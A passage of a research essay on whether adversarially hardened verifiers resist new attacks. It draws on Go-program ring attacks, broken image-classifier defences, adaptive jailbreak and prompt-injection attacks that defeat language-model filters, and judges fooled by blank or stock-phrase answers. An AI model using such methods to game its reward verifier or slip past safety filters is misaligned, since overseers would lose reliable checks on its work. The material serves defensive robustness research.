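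| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
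| Ninth defender | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Ninth defender | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Ninth defender | Stall | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the original adversary's share at 14%; the 10% is a later estimate by Tseng and colleagues.)

The ninth defender was still superhuman in ordinary play, although the undefended network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Nine rounds of training had therefore reduced its strength somewhat without removing the cyclic weakness.

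### Why rings are hard to learn

KataGo's architecture may be part of the explanation. It used a convolutional network, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points. To judge a long chain of stones, such a network has to pass information along the chain, and a method that works for ordinary chains may fail when a chain closes into a ring. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, recalls testing other programs in about 2020 and finding the same misjudgements. He concluded that the weakness was fundamental to programs trained in this way with standard convolutional networks.

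Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, it was about as strong as the best human professionals or slightly stronger. An adversary fine-tuned from the original cyclic one still beat it in 78% of games. The attacker had used more than four times as much compute in total as the defender, because the transformer's training was short. But the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, also won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. As the transformer trained, it became stronger at ordinary Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary.

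Tseng and colleagues built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only 1.7%. The transformer could evaluate a very similar position, so the ring itself caused the mistake. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%.

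Architecture may still make some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers. They played 30 games from each of 24 positions in which the original adversary had already set up a ring. The adversary beat their purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so the result does not show how it would fare against an attack designed for it.

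Tseng and colleagues suggest that the weakness may come from self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. Self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on human games and the convolutional one still lost often. But rings of stones are rare in both self-play and human games, so either kind of training may leave a network with too few examples.

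The number of possible ring positions makes the shortage worse. The ring can be large or small, the group inside can be safe or in danger, and the stones outside can be in their own race to avoid capture. An adversary needs only one combination that the network misjudges, and has no incentive to find others once it is winning. Each round of training may therefore cover only a small part of the family.

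A person who understands one cyclic attack will almost certainly know how to stop all these variations, by watching the ring and capturing the group inside. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks failed to learn this general feature, even though it decided the game in many training examples. They infer this from the networks' play and did not look for the feature inside them, but the repeated success of new variants is hard to explain if the networks had learned it.

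Newer networks may resist the attack better, but published tests with newly trained adversaries appear to stop at the network of May 2024. KataGo's training log lists stronger networks up to April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a Go analysis service, reports a later release based on transformers. The ratings in the log come from games between KataGo networks. Rings seldom form in those games, so the ratings barely measure this weakness. The earlier transformer's failure is a reason to doubt that changing the architecture alone solved the problem, but the new networks are much stronger and have had more training on attack positions.

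### Signs that the defences did more than patch

Some results from the nine rounds support the hopeful view. At 4,096 visits, the atari and stall adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended network. Both had stopped improving. But the protection depended on search. At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network at that level.

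The defenders' training also helped them resist a cyclic attack they had not trained on. The adversary fine-tuned against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the ninth defender. Resistance to that adversary grew over the first four rounds and then levelled off. The ninth adversary, which had trained against the ninth defender, did better against the December 2023 network, winning 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

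Tseng and colleagues' records also allow a rough check of whether new attacks took more computing to find in later rounds. The defender's search, measured in visits, increased only after the adversary won often enough, so the number of visits reached indicates how far each attack got.

| Round | Training the defender (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary faced in training |
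|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

From round 1 to round 5, the adversaries generally needed more computing or were less successful, as the hopeful view predicts. But the runs were not directly comparable. The computing total for round 4 includes about 420 GPU-days on a training schedule that Tseng and colleagues later judged unnecessary. From that round on, they also used a different setting that probably made the defender play better during training. They stopped the attacks in rounds 6 and 8 after about 300 GPU-days, partly to save computing.

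The ninth adversary beat every defender in the series even at 4,096 visits, including those from rounds 5, 6 and 8, whose own adversaries had done poorly. Tseng and colleagues think those adversaries probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. They allow that attacks may have become harder to find, but those defenders seemed robust at least partly because the search had missed attacks that worked.

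Known attacks, by contrast, took little computing to stop. Over the nine rounds, the defenders needed 282 GPU-days of training and the adversaries 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender usually learned to beat a given adversary within a few days of computing. It was harder to find enough different attacks to train on, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection might make a Go program fully robust. They propose finding attacks faster, generalising better from each example, and training with populations of strategies. Nine rounds with one adversary at a time were not enough in their experiments, which leave open whether many more would be.

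By narrowing the network's weaknesses, training also seems to have made some attacks harder to carry out. The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied it more. The team's Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce this attack by hand against KataGo at 512 visits. After seeing the attack with the larger ring, however, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

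### How far a Go program resembles a verifier

KataGo's network has much in common with a verifier. Both are learned models that score something, either a position or an answer, and both face an adversary that trains against a frozen copy. When KataGo's network scores a lost position as an almost certain win, it makes the same kind of mistake as a verifier that accepts a wrong answer. The 11-by-11 test is the closest comparison, because the program had to judge a single position rather than play a game.

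In a full game, however, KataGo must choose a long series of moves while the adversary steers it towards positions it may misjudge. One serious mistake can lose the game, so even rare misjudgements can produce a high loss rate. But KataGo also has many chances to notice the danger, and it can search ahead before each move. A verifier usually gives one verdict on a finished answer that the prover wrote without interruption. An attack win rate of 42% in Go therefore cannot be converted into an expected false positive rate for a verifier.

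KataGo has to keep playing when a position becomes confusing, but a verifier can also reject an answer because its reasoning is unclear, even if the answer might be right. The prover then has to make its work easier to check. This might make verifiers easier to make robust, though they would reject some correct answers. But a prover can write far more kinds of answer than a Go player has moves, so an attacker has more places to look for the verifier's mistakes.

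The training methods also differed. Kirchner and colleagues restarted the verifier from the same initial weights in every round, whereas Tseng and colleagues kept fine-tuning the previous defender. Fine-tuning might tend to produce narrow corrections to how the network already judges positions, while a network trained on all the attacks from the start might learn a more general rule. Neither team tested this in Go.

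The Go results are a reason for caution about the checkability experiments, in which no attacker broke the later, larger verifiers within 8,000 training steps. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high search, so an attack stopped at a fixed limit could be close to success. The ninth adversary, whose training had taken it through the whole series, also beat defenders that had withstood the adversaries trained against them. A harder test of a checkability-trained verifier would start from a prover that had already beaten several earlier verifiers and run the attack well beyond 8,000 steps.

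## The view that robustness reaches only as far as the attacks optimised against: a decade of broken defences

Go programs are a single case with one persistent weakness, but the record for image classifiers is longer. Researchers have proposed defences for them for more than ten years, and other researchers have broken most of these. The one method that has held up is a form of adversarial training. The third view, which lies between the other two, is that training protects a verifier only as far as the search for attacks could reach. The main evidence for it is the difference between this method and the ones that failed.

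### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In a standard test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, so its correct label doesn't change. Defenders therefore don't have to relabel attack examples, whereas developers of verifiers often have to work out the correct label for each one.

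Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's goal as a min-max objective:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the attacker's change, which must come from the allowed set S, and L for the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. In the min-max version, the inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed change to each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the average of those worst losses. The order of play is the same as in Anil and colleagues' game where the verifier commits first. If the final value is close to zero, almost no image has an allowed change that fools the network.

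Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The search starts from a random point within the allowed range. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss, takes a small step of size α that way, and clips any value that has left the range:

x_(t+1) = Clip( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

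With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a colour value of 100 might start at 103, move to 105 and 107, and stop at 108. After seven steps, the network trains on the altered image with its correct label. The search then starts again on the next images, attacking the network with its updated weights.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step version of the attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

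### When the training attack is too weak

Running several steps of search for every training image is slow, so earlier work often used a single step of the full allowed size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16, the network's accuracy against one-step attacks was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. The training gave almost no protection against a stronger, multi-step attack with the same limit, which reduced the network's accuracy to 1.5% and the ordinary network's to 0.7%.

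Some of their networks even scored higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones. A one-step attack that uses the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network could learn to infer the label from the change. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It resembles the problem with the gated reward in checkability training, where a verifier could do well by recognising the sneaky prover's style.

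A subtler failure comes from the training objective. Suppose the most damaging change to an image produces a loss of 3, but a one-step search finds a change with a loss of 2. Training minimises only the loss that the search finds. It can do this by making the network more robust, which also lowers the loss of 3. Or it can change how the network responds to inputs very close to the image, so that the gradient points in a useless direction. The search then finds a change with a loss of only 0.2, but the change with a loss of 3 still works.

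*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that training ImageNet networks against a one-step attack made the attack worse at finding damaging changes to images. One hardened network misclassified 26.6% of images when the attack used that network's own gradient, and 36.3% when it used the gradient of a different, undefended network, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Changes computed from the hardened network were also weak against an undefended one, producing an error rate of 36.4%, compared with 69.6% for changes computed from the undefended network's own gradient. The team compared this effect of training to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

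Small changes to the training attack can determine whether a defence works. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks that started from the unaltered image. The network correctly classified 85.18% of unaltered images but 0.00% of those altered by a 50-step attack. When they started each training attack from a random point in the allowed range, accuracy under the same test rose to 44.01%. When they kept the random start but doubled the step size, it fell back to 0.00%.

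This pattern arises from how far each step moves the colour values. A full-sized step from an unaltered image changes nearly every value by exactly 8, up or down. A step of 16 from a random start does the same after clipping cuts it back. A network trained on either learns to handle only those extreme changes. A step of 8 from a random start often produces smaller changes, so training covers more of the range. A search that takes little compute can therefore be good enough, provided it does not keep producing the same narrow kind of attack.

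Verifiers could fail in the same way. If a hardened verifier gives almost every wrong answer the same low score, a sneaky prover learns little about which answers to build on. The prover would then succeed less often, even if a wrong answer that could convince the verifier still existed.

### Defences that hide their weaknesses

Some defences block the search by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways this happens. A defence may contain a step with no useful gradient, add randomness that makes each gradient misleading, or chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

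Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker can't use it to find images that fool the network. Such images still exist, and Athalye and colleagues found them by running the network as usual but substituting a smooth approximation of the encoding when they computed the gradient. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

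Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The two they did not break were the method of Mądry and colleagues and a related one whose developers had claimed much less robustness.

They also listed warning signs that a defence is only blocking the search: one-step attacks beat multi-step attacks, attackers without access to the network beat attackers with it, or random guessing finds attacks where the gradient finds none. Developers could look for similar signs in a hardened verifier. If wrong answers written to fool some other verifier succeed more often than answers from a prover trained against this one, the prover's training has probably stalled, and its failure is little evidence that the verifier is robust.

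Detectors are the closest equivalent to verifiers in this literature, because they accept or reject an input. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all. Two of the methods trained a network to recognise attacked images. On a set of handwritten digits, these detectors caught about 98% of new examples made by the same attack. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack's objective so that it had to fool the classifier and the detector together. The new attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%. An attacker without access to one of the detectors, who instead trained a copy on separate data, still succeeded 98% of the time.

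Another detector ran a randomised network many times and rejected images on which the runs disagreed. The first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They realised that their objective was hard to optimise with gradient descent, changed it, and defeated the detector. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the defence was fairly robust.

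By 2020, most developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although nearly all had already been tested this way. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

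One of the thirteen used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class of image. The team initially expected this defence to hold. But the developers had tested it with an attack designed to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only one. An attack that targeted the classes one at a time did much better.

The table compares accuracy under the original test's attack with accuracy under a stronger attack. The detector figures use a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary images.

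| Defence | Original attack | Stronger attack | Who reported the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training (ImageNet) | 73.9% | 1.5% | Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 |
| PixelDefend, which shifts images towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 |
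| Class detectors combined with a classifier | 30% | 11% | Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 |
| Class detectors alone | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 45.8% | 47% | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |

All rows except the first are for CIFAR-10, with a limit of about 8. The last figure rose slightly, probably because of small differences in set-up.

Thermometer encoding and ME-Net both did worse than multi-step adversarial training alone. In each case, the extra component had weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained on the changes that a better attack would find. The 2020 team proposed an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem" that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

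### How far the surviving method protects

Multi-step adversarial training probably survived because its search finds changes to an image that raise the loss almost as much as any allowed change could. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Changes that raise the loss much more might still exist, but following the gradient was unlikely to find them. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists this search will resist every attack that relies on gradients.

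The conjecture has held up well. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate under an attack with a different objective, close to the 45.8% under their own attack. It also lacked the warning signs of obfuscated gradients, since one-step attacks did worse than multi-step ones and attackers without access did worse than those with it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, even though researchers with full access to the weights have tried for years to break it.

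Adversarial training does more than patch known exploits, because the network also resists new changes to new images, including changes found by other algorithms. But the protection holds only within S, the set of changes allowed in training. The digit-recognition network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply once the changes were slightly larger than those used in training, and networks trained on one type of change often remain vulnerable to other types.

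Even within S, the protection is partial. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defences, ranks methods by measured accuracy under attack and invites researchers to submit better attacks. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces the leaderboard from about 2024. The top entry, from 2023, classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly and 71.07% under attack. Its accuracy under attack was 25 points above the 2017 result of Mądry and colleagues, and its training used an extra 50 million synthetic images. An attacker could still find a successful change for nearly a quarter of the images that the network otherwise got right. Newer entries may have narrowed this gap, but it remained large after six years of work on a small, precisely defined set of attacks.

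*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that the method scales poorly to larger models and that robustness still reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Defences with mathematical guarantees avoid the uncertainty about unseen attacks within S, but usually cover only very small changes.

### Language-model defences

Much of this history repeated itself with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for a user. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most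 of them.

Developers had hardened three of the twelve defences by training on attack examples. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of attempts on a standard set of harmful requests. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case the team tried. MetaSecAlign, also a defence against prompt injection, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96% of the adapted ones.

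Four other defences were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, much as a verifier accepts or rejects an answer. Attackers who could see the filter's score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. In a selected set of cases, each pairing a task with a defence, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%.

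Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed or weak set of attacks does not generalise. They argue that only training that optimises the attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the space of attacks it used. Their own results fit the first claim well. The second claim rests on the image studies, because none of their twelve tests shows such training making a language-model defence robust.

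One result even seems to count against it. Data Sentinel is a detector fine-tuned with a min-max objective, and its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case, though they tested only two tasks. They made the model perform a different task from the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as for an undefended model.

The most likely explanation is that the search used to train Data Sentinel fell far short of the inner maximum. Nasr and colleagues note that gradient-based search is still unreliable for text, where small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They did not retrain the detector against their own attacks, so this explanation remains untested. The image results suggest it is at least plausible, since the right objective did not help networks trained against weak attacks.

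### What this implies for verifiers

For a verifier, S is the set of wrong answers that a prover may write, and the sneaky prover searches that set. The middle view predicts that a hardened verifier will resist new provers that search in much the same way as the sneaky prover, but may fail against a different model family, a human expert or an attacker who uses the verifier's weights. The main checkability results fit this prediction, since every attacker came from the model family that had supplied the training attacks. The hopeful view predicts the same results, so those experiments cannot distinguish between the two views.

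The runs that used the score-only reward for hardening are more informative, because their protection did not reliably extend to attackers with other rewards. Changing the reward alone may have led the prover to wrong answers that the search during training had rarely reached.

An image network trains against a newly computed attack on each training image, and each attack takes only a few gradient steps to compute. In Go, each round of search took hundreds of GPU-days and usually produced variations on one kind of ring. The Go defenders therefore never trained against anything close to the worst case. Their failure shows how hard a thorough search can be when the attacker has to discover a strategy, but not that training against such a search would have failed too.

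Sneaky provers fall somewhere between the two. They can attempt thousands of answers, but checkability training updates the attacks only between rounds, so the pool contains answers that exploit the weaknesses of earlier verifiers and may miss those of the new one. Cascade adversarial training was a similar method for images. It added multi-step attacks computed on one network to the training data of a second, and used only one-step attacks while the second network was training. When Athalye and colleagues compared results at about half the usual limit, the second network was about 16% accurate under attack, compared with more than 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

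The comparison is inexact because cascade training built its pool once, while checkability training adds to its pool every round. But it suggests that updating the attacks more often could matter. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether many short rounds make a verifier more robust than a few long ones.

A weakness of the middle view is that a prover's reach is hard to define. For images, researchers specify S and the search algorithm in advance. For a sneaky prover, the reach depends on its starting model, reward, training budget and luck. After the fact, anyone can describe a successful attack as outside the prover's reach and a failed one as inside it, so the view predicts nothing. To test it, researchers would have to state beforehand which attacks a prover could find, perhaps by training many provers against the same verifier and recording the exploits they find. They could then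 harden the verifier on some of those exploits and see whether it resists the rest better than it resists attacks from other sources.

### Broken defences can still raise costs

Security researchers usually count a defence as broken if any attack within the threat model succeeds. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues likewise gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware is nothing like a cipher that no existing technology could break.

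By that standard, the record is very poor. But the standard doesn't measure how hard the attacks were, which matters to developers of verifiers. Some of the broken defences did make attacks harder. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated on handwritten digits forced the attacker to make changes nearly twice as large, large enough that people could begin to notice them. MELON, a detector of prompt injections, let through 76% of attacks by an attacker who knew nothing about how it worked and 95% by one with full knowledge. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

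A prover trains for a limited number of steps, so a verifier may survive a training run even if a longer search would break it. The number of steps that Kirchner and colleagues recorded measures how much search it takes to break a verifier, and the increase over the rounds is valuable whether or not the later verifiers were sound. The middle view is compatible with this increase, as long as nobody takes it as a sign that no exploits remain.

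The same argument has limits when the attacker is a model in training. Reinforcement learning gives the prover feedback on a very large number of attempts, so the prover is a far more persistent attacker than the casual users a filter might stop. Exploits can also be easy to reuse. An image attacker usually has to compute a new change for each photograph, but a prover that finds a phrase the verifier always accepts can add it to every later answer with almost no extra computation. The verifier is therefore protected mainly by the difficulty of finding an exploit the first time, and only while that takes more computation than the training run has available.

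## Does hardening carry over to kinds of attack left out of training?

The hopeful and middle views differ on attacks outside the range that the sneaky provers searched. Researchers can compare the two views by hardening a verifier against some kinds of attack and testing it with others. Kirchner and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind by varying the attackers' reward, and the outcome depended on which reward they had used for hardening. Broader tests are rare. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have tried most remedies for verifier errors against only one kind of error.

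### Building a held-out test

Researchers collect attacks from several sources and group them by mechanism, meaning the fault in the verifier that makes them work. Appearance is an unreliable guide to mechanism because attacks that look different can exploit the same fault. For example, a stray comma and a cheerful opening sentence may both succeed because the verifier approves any answer that does not state a wrong result. Researchers then harden the verifier against some groups and test it on the rest. They should repeat this with different groups left out, since any one group may happen to be easy to resist.

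A test of whether hardening carries over has to run the same left-out attacks on both the hardened and unhardened verifiers, because the unhardened one may already resist some of them. The test also has to check that the hardened verifier still accepts correct answers, preferably in formats that differ from its training data.

A common shortcut is to train on a random half of the attacks from one search and test on the other half. Suppose a search finds 100 attack strings, of which 88 are stock phrases, 8 are fake quotations from the answer key and 4 are stray formatting marks. The test half will contain about 44 phrases, 4 quotations and 2 marks. A verifier that has learned only to reject stock phrases will accept about 6 of these 50 strings, a false positive rate of 12%. A verifier trained on the other half will probably do better, because that half also contains a few quotations and marks.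 If the researchers keep every fake quotation out of training, the verifier may accept all 8. The random split measures how well the verifier handles more attacks from the same search, and even under the middle view it should handle those well.

### Evidence from images

Image researchers can define kinds of attack precisely. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against three kinds: small changes to every colour value, large changes to a few values, and rotating and shifting the picture. A network trained on small changes classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between small changes and large changes to a few values. It fell to 8.7% when the choice was instead between small changes and rotating and shifting.

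Protection carried over better between some kinds of attack than others. A network trained on concentrated changes was still 53.4% accurate against changes spread over the whole image, while a network trained on rotations was 0% accurate against those spread-out changes. Training on both spread-out and concentrated changes gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either, fairly close to the 66.2% that Tramèr and Boneh calculated as the best they could expect. Training on both spread-out changes and rotations gave 65.7%, but an attacker who combined weaker versions of the two lowered accuracy to 56.0%, so training on unmixed examples of each did not fully protect against mixtures.

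They also proved that two kinds of robustness can conflict. In their example, a classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can erase the weak correlations but cannot flip the strong feature, while an attacker who can make one large change can flip the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. Because each attack destroys the evidence that the other leaves intact, the classifier's error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing, whatever features it relies on. A wrong proof keeps its flaw however well the prover disguises it, so a verifier that could find the flaw would not have to make this trade-off.

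In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark from six kinds of attack that developers are asked not to train on, including artificial fog, artificial snow and warping. For each kind, they add up a network's accuracy at six attack strengths and express the sum as a percentage of the total for the best networks trained on that attack. The table shows networks trained on small changes to every colour value.

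| Limit on changes in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against the trained kind | Mean score against the six held-out kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some protection carried over, since the score against held-out attacks tripled as the limit rose to 4. Above 4, stronger training still improved the score against the trained attack but reduced the score against the held-out ones. A developer who tested only against the trained attack would have raised the limit past the best setting. Kang and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the networks were fitting one kind of attack too closely.

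A defender can try to define a set of changes wide enough to include future attacks, instead of adding kinds of attack one at a time. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this by using a neural network to measure how different two images look, and training against any change that keeps this distance small. It concludes that the distance closely approximates human perception and that the resulting defences generalise to unforeseen attacks. The paper suggests extending the method to text. This would not be simple for a verifier, because a wrong answer need not resemble any particular original.

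### Judges that accept near-empty answers

The simplest attacks on language-model judges are responses with almost no content. Zhao and colleagues gave each judge a question, the reference answer and a response, and asked only whether the response matched the reference. Ten of the test responses contained no answer. Four of these were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock openings of a solution. Averaged over five sets of problems, the acceptance rates for these ten responses were 80.6% for Llama3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 and 6.0% for o1. Despite its low average, Claude 4 accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

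Their retrained judge, Master-RM, was trained on 160,000 ordinary graded answers and the 20,000 opening sentences. An earlier judge, Qwen2.5-RLVR, serves as a control because it was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same graded answers, without the opening sentences. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later tested both judges on a much larger pool of attack strings in *AdvJudge-Zero*. The last column shows the share of problems on which at least one of these strings worked, averaged over four sets of problems.

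| Judge | Training | Ten empty responses, average | Ten empty responses, worst case | New pool, at least one string accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None for judging | 12.6% | 31.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 6.2% |
| Master-RM (7B) | The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

Most of the improvement on the ten responses came from ordinary training in how to judge. Adding sentences to the training data removed most of the remaining false acceptances, and the effect partly carried over to other kinds of attack. Although all the added examples were sentences, the acceptance rate on one set of open questions fell from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space and from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon.

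The additions made almost no difference against the new pool, which Zhao and colleagues could not have learned with empty responses alone. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for Qwen2.5-RLVR, so its low rates did not come from rejecting good answers.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested verifiers on 13 kinds of attack, including gibberish, misleading prefixes and injected instructions. Fine-tuning one small verifier on graded answers made it more accurate but also easier to fool with five of the six kinds of attack for which the paper gives detailed results. Its acceptance rate for misleading prefixes rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of attacks in each of the six categories. In a reinforcement learning run,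 its rewards also stayed within 0.004 of those from GPT-4o, the reference grader.

A verifier can therefore reject most unfamiliar attacks because of its design or ordinary training, without any adversarial training. But giving a direct verdict is not enough by itself, since the general-purpose judges in *AdvJudge-Zero* also gave their verdict in the first word and were very easy to fool.

### One recipe with two outcomes

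Li and colleagues wanted attacks that a model might plausibly write during training. They used the text predictions of six general-purpose judges to propose short strings, and kept those that changed a verdict from "no" to "yes". In the main tests, the string replaced the whole answer. They counted a problem as vulnerable if at least one string in the pool worked, and by that measure over 90% of problems were vulnerable in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and problem set.

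This way of counting depends heavily on the size of the pool. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the best single string worked on 32.7% of problems, the best ten together on 61.5%, and all 936 together on 99.85%.

Hardening trained a small set of added weights on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers with short lead-ins, labelled "yes". The other half, labelled "no", were attack strings on their own, attack strings placed in a sentence, and ordinary wrong answers. The training strings came only from models in the judge's own family, such as Llama or Qwen, and the held-out strings came only from other families. Because the test held out attacks by source, the held-out attacks could still have worked by the same mechanisms as the training attacks.

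The researchers compared two ways of choosing the strings. In random sampling, every string was equally likely to be chosen. In balanced sampling, they sorted the strings into nine classes, then for each example picked a class at random and chose a string from it.

| Judge | Hardening | Training pool accepted | Held-out pool accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% | 98.5% |
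| Omni-Judge | Random sampling | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Omni-Judge | Balanced sampling | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Random sampling | 3.7% | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Balanced sampling | 3.8% | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | None | 4.8% | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | Random sampling | 1.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | Balanced sampling | 2.9% | 0.6% | 100% |

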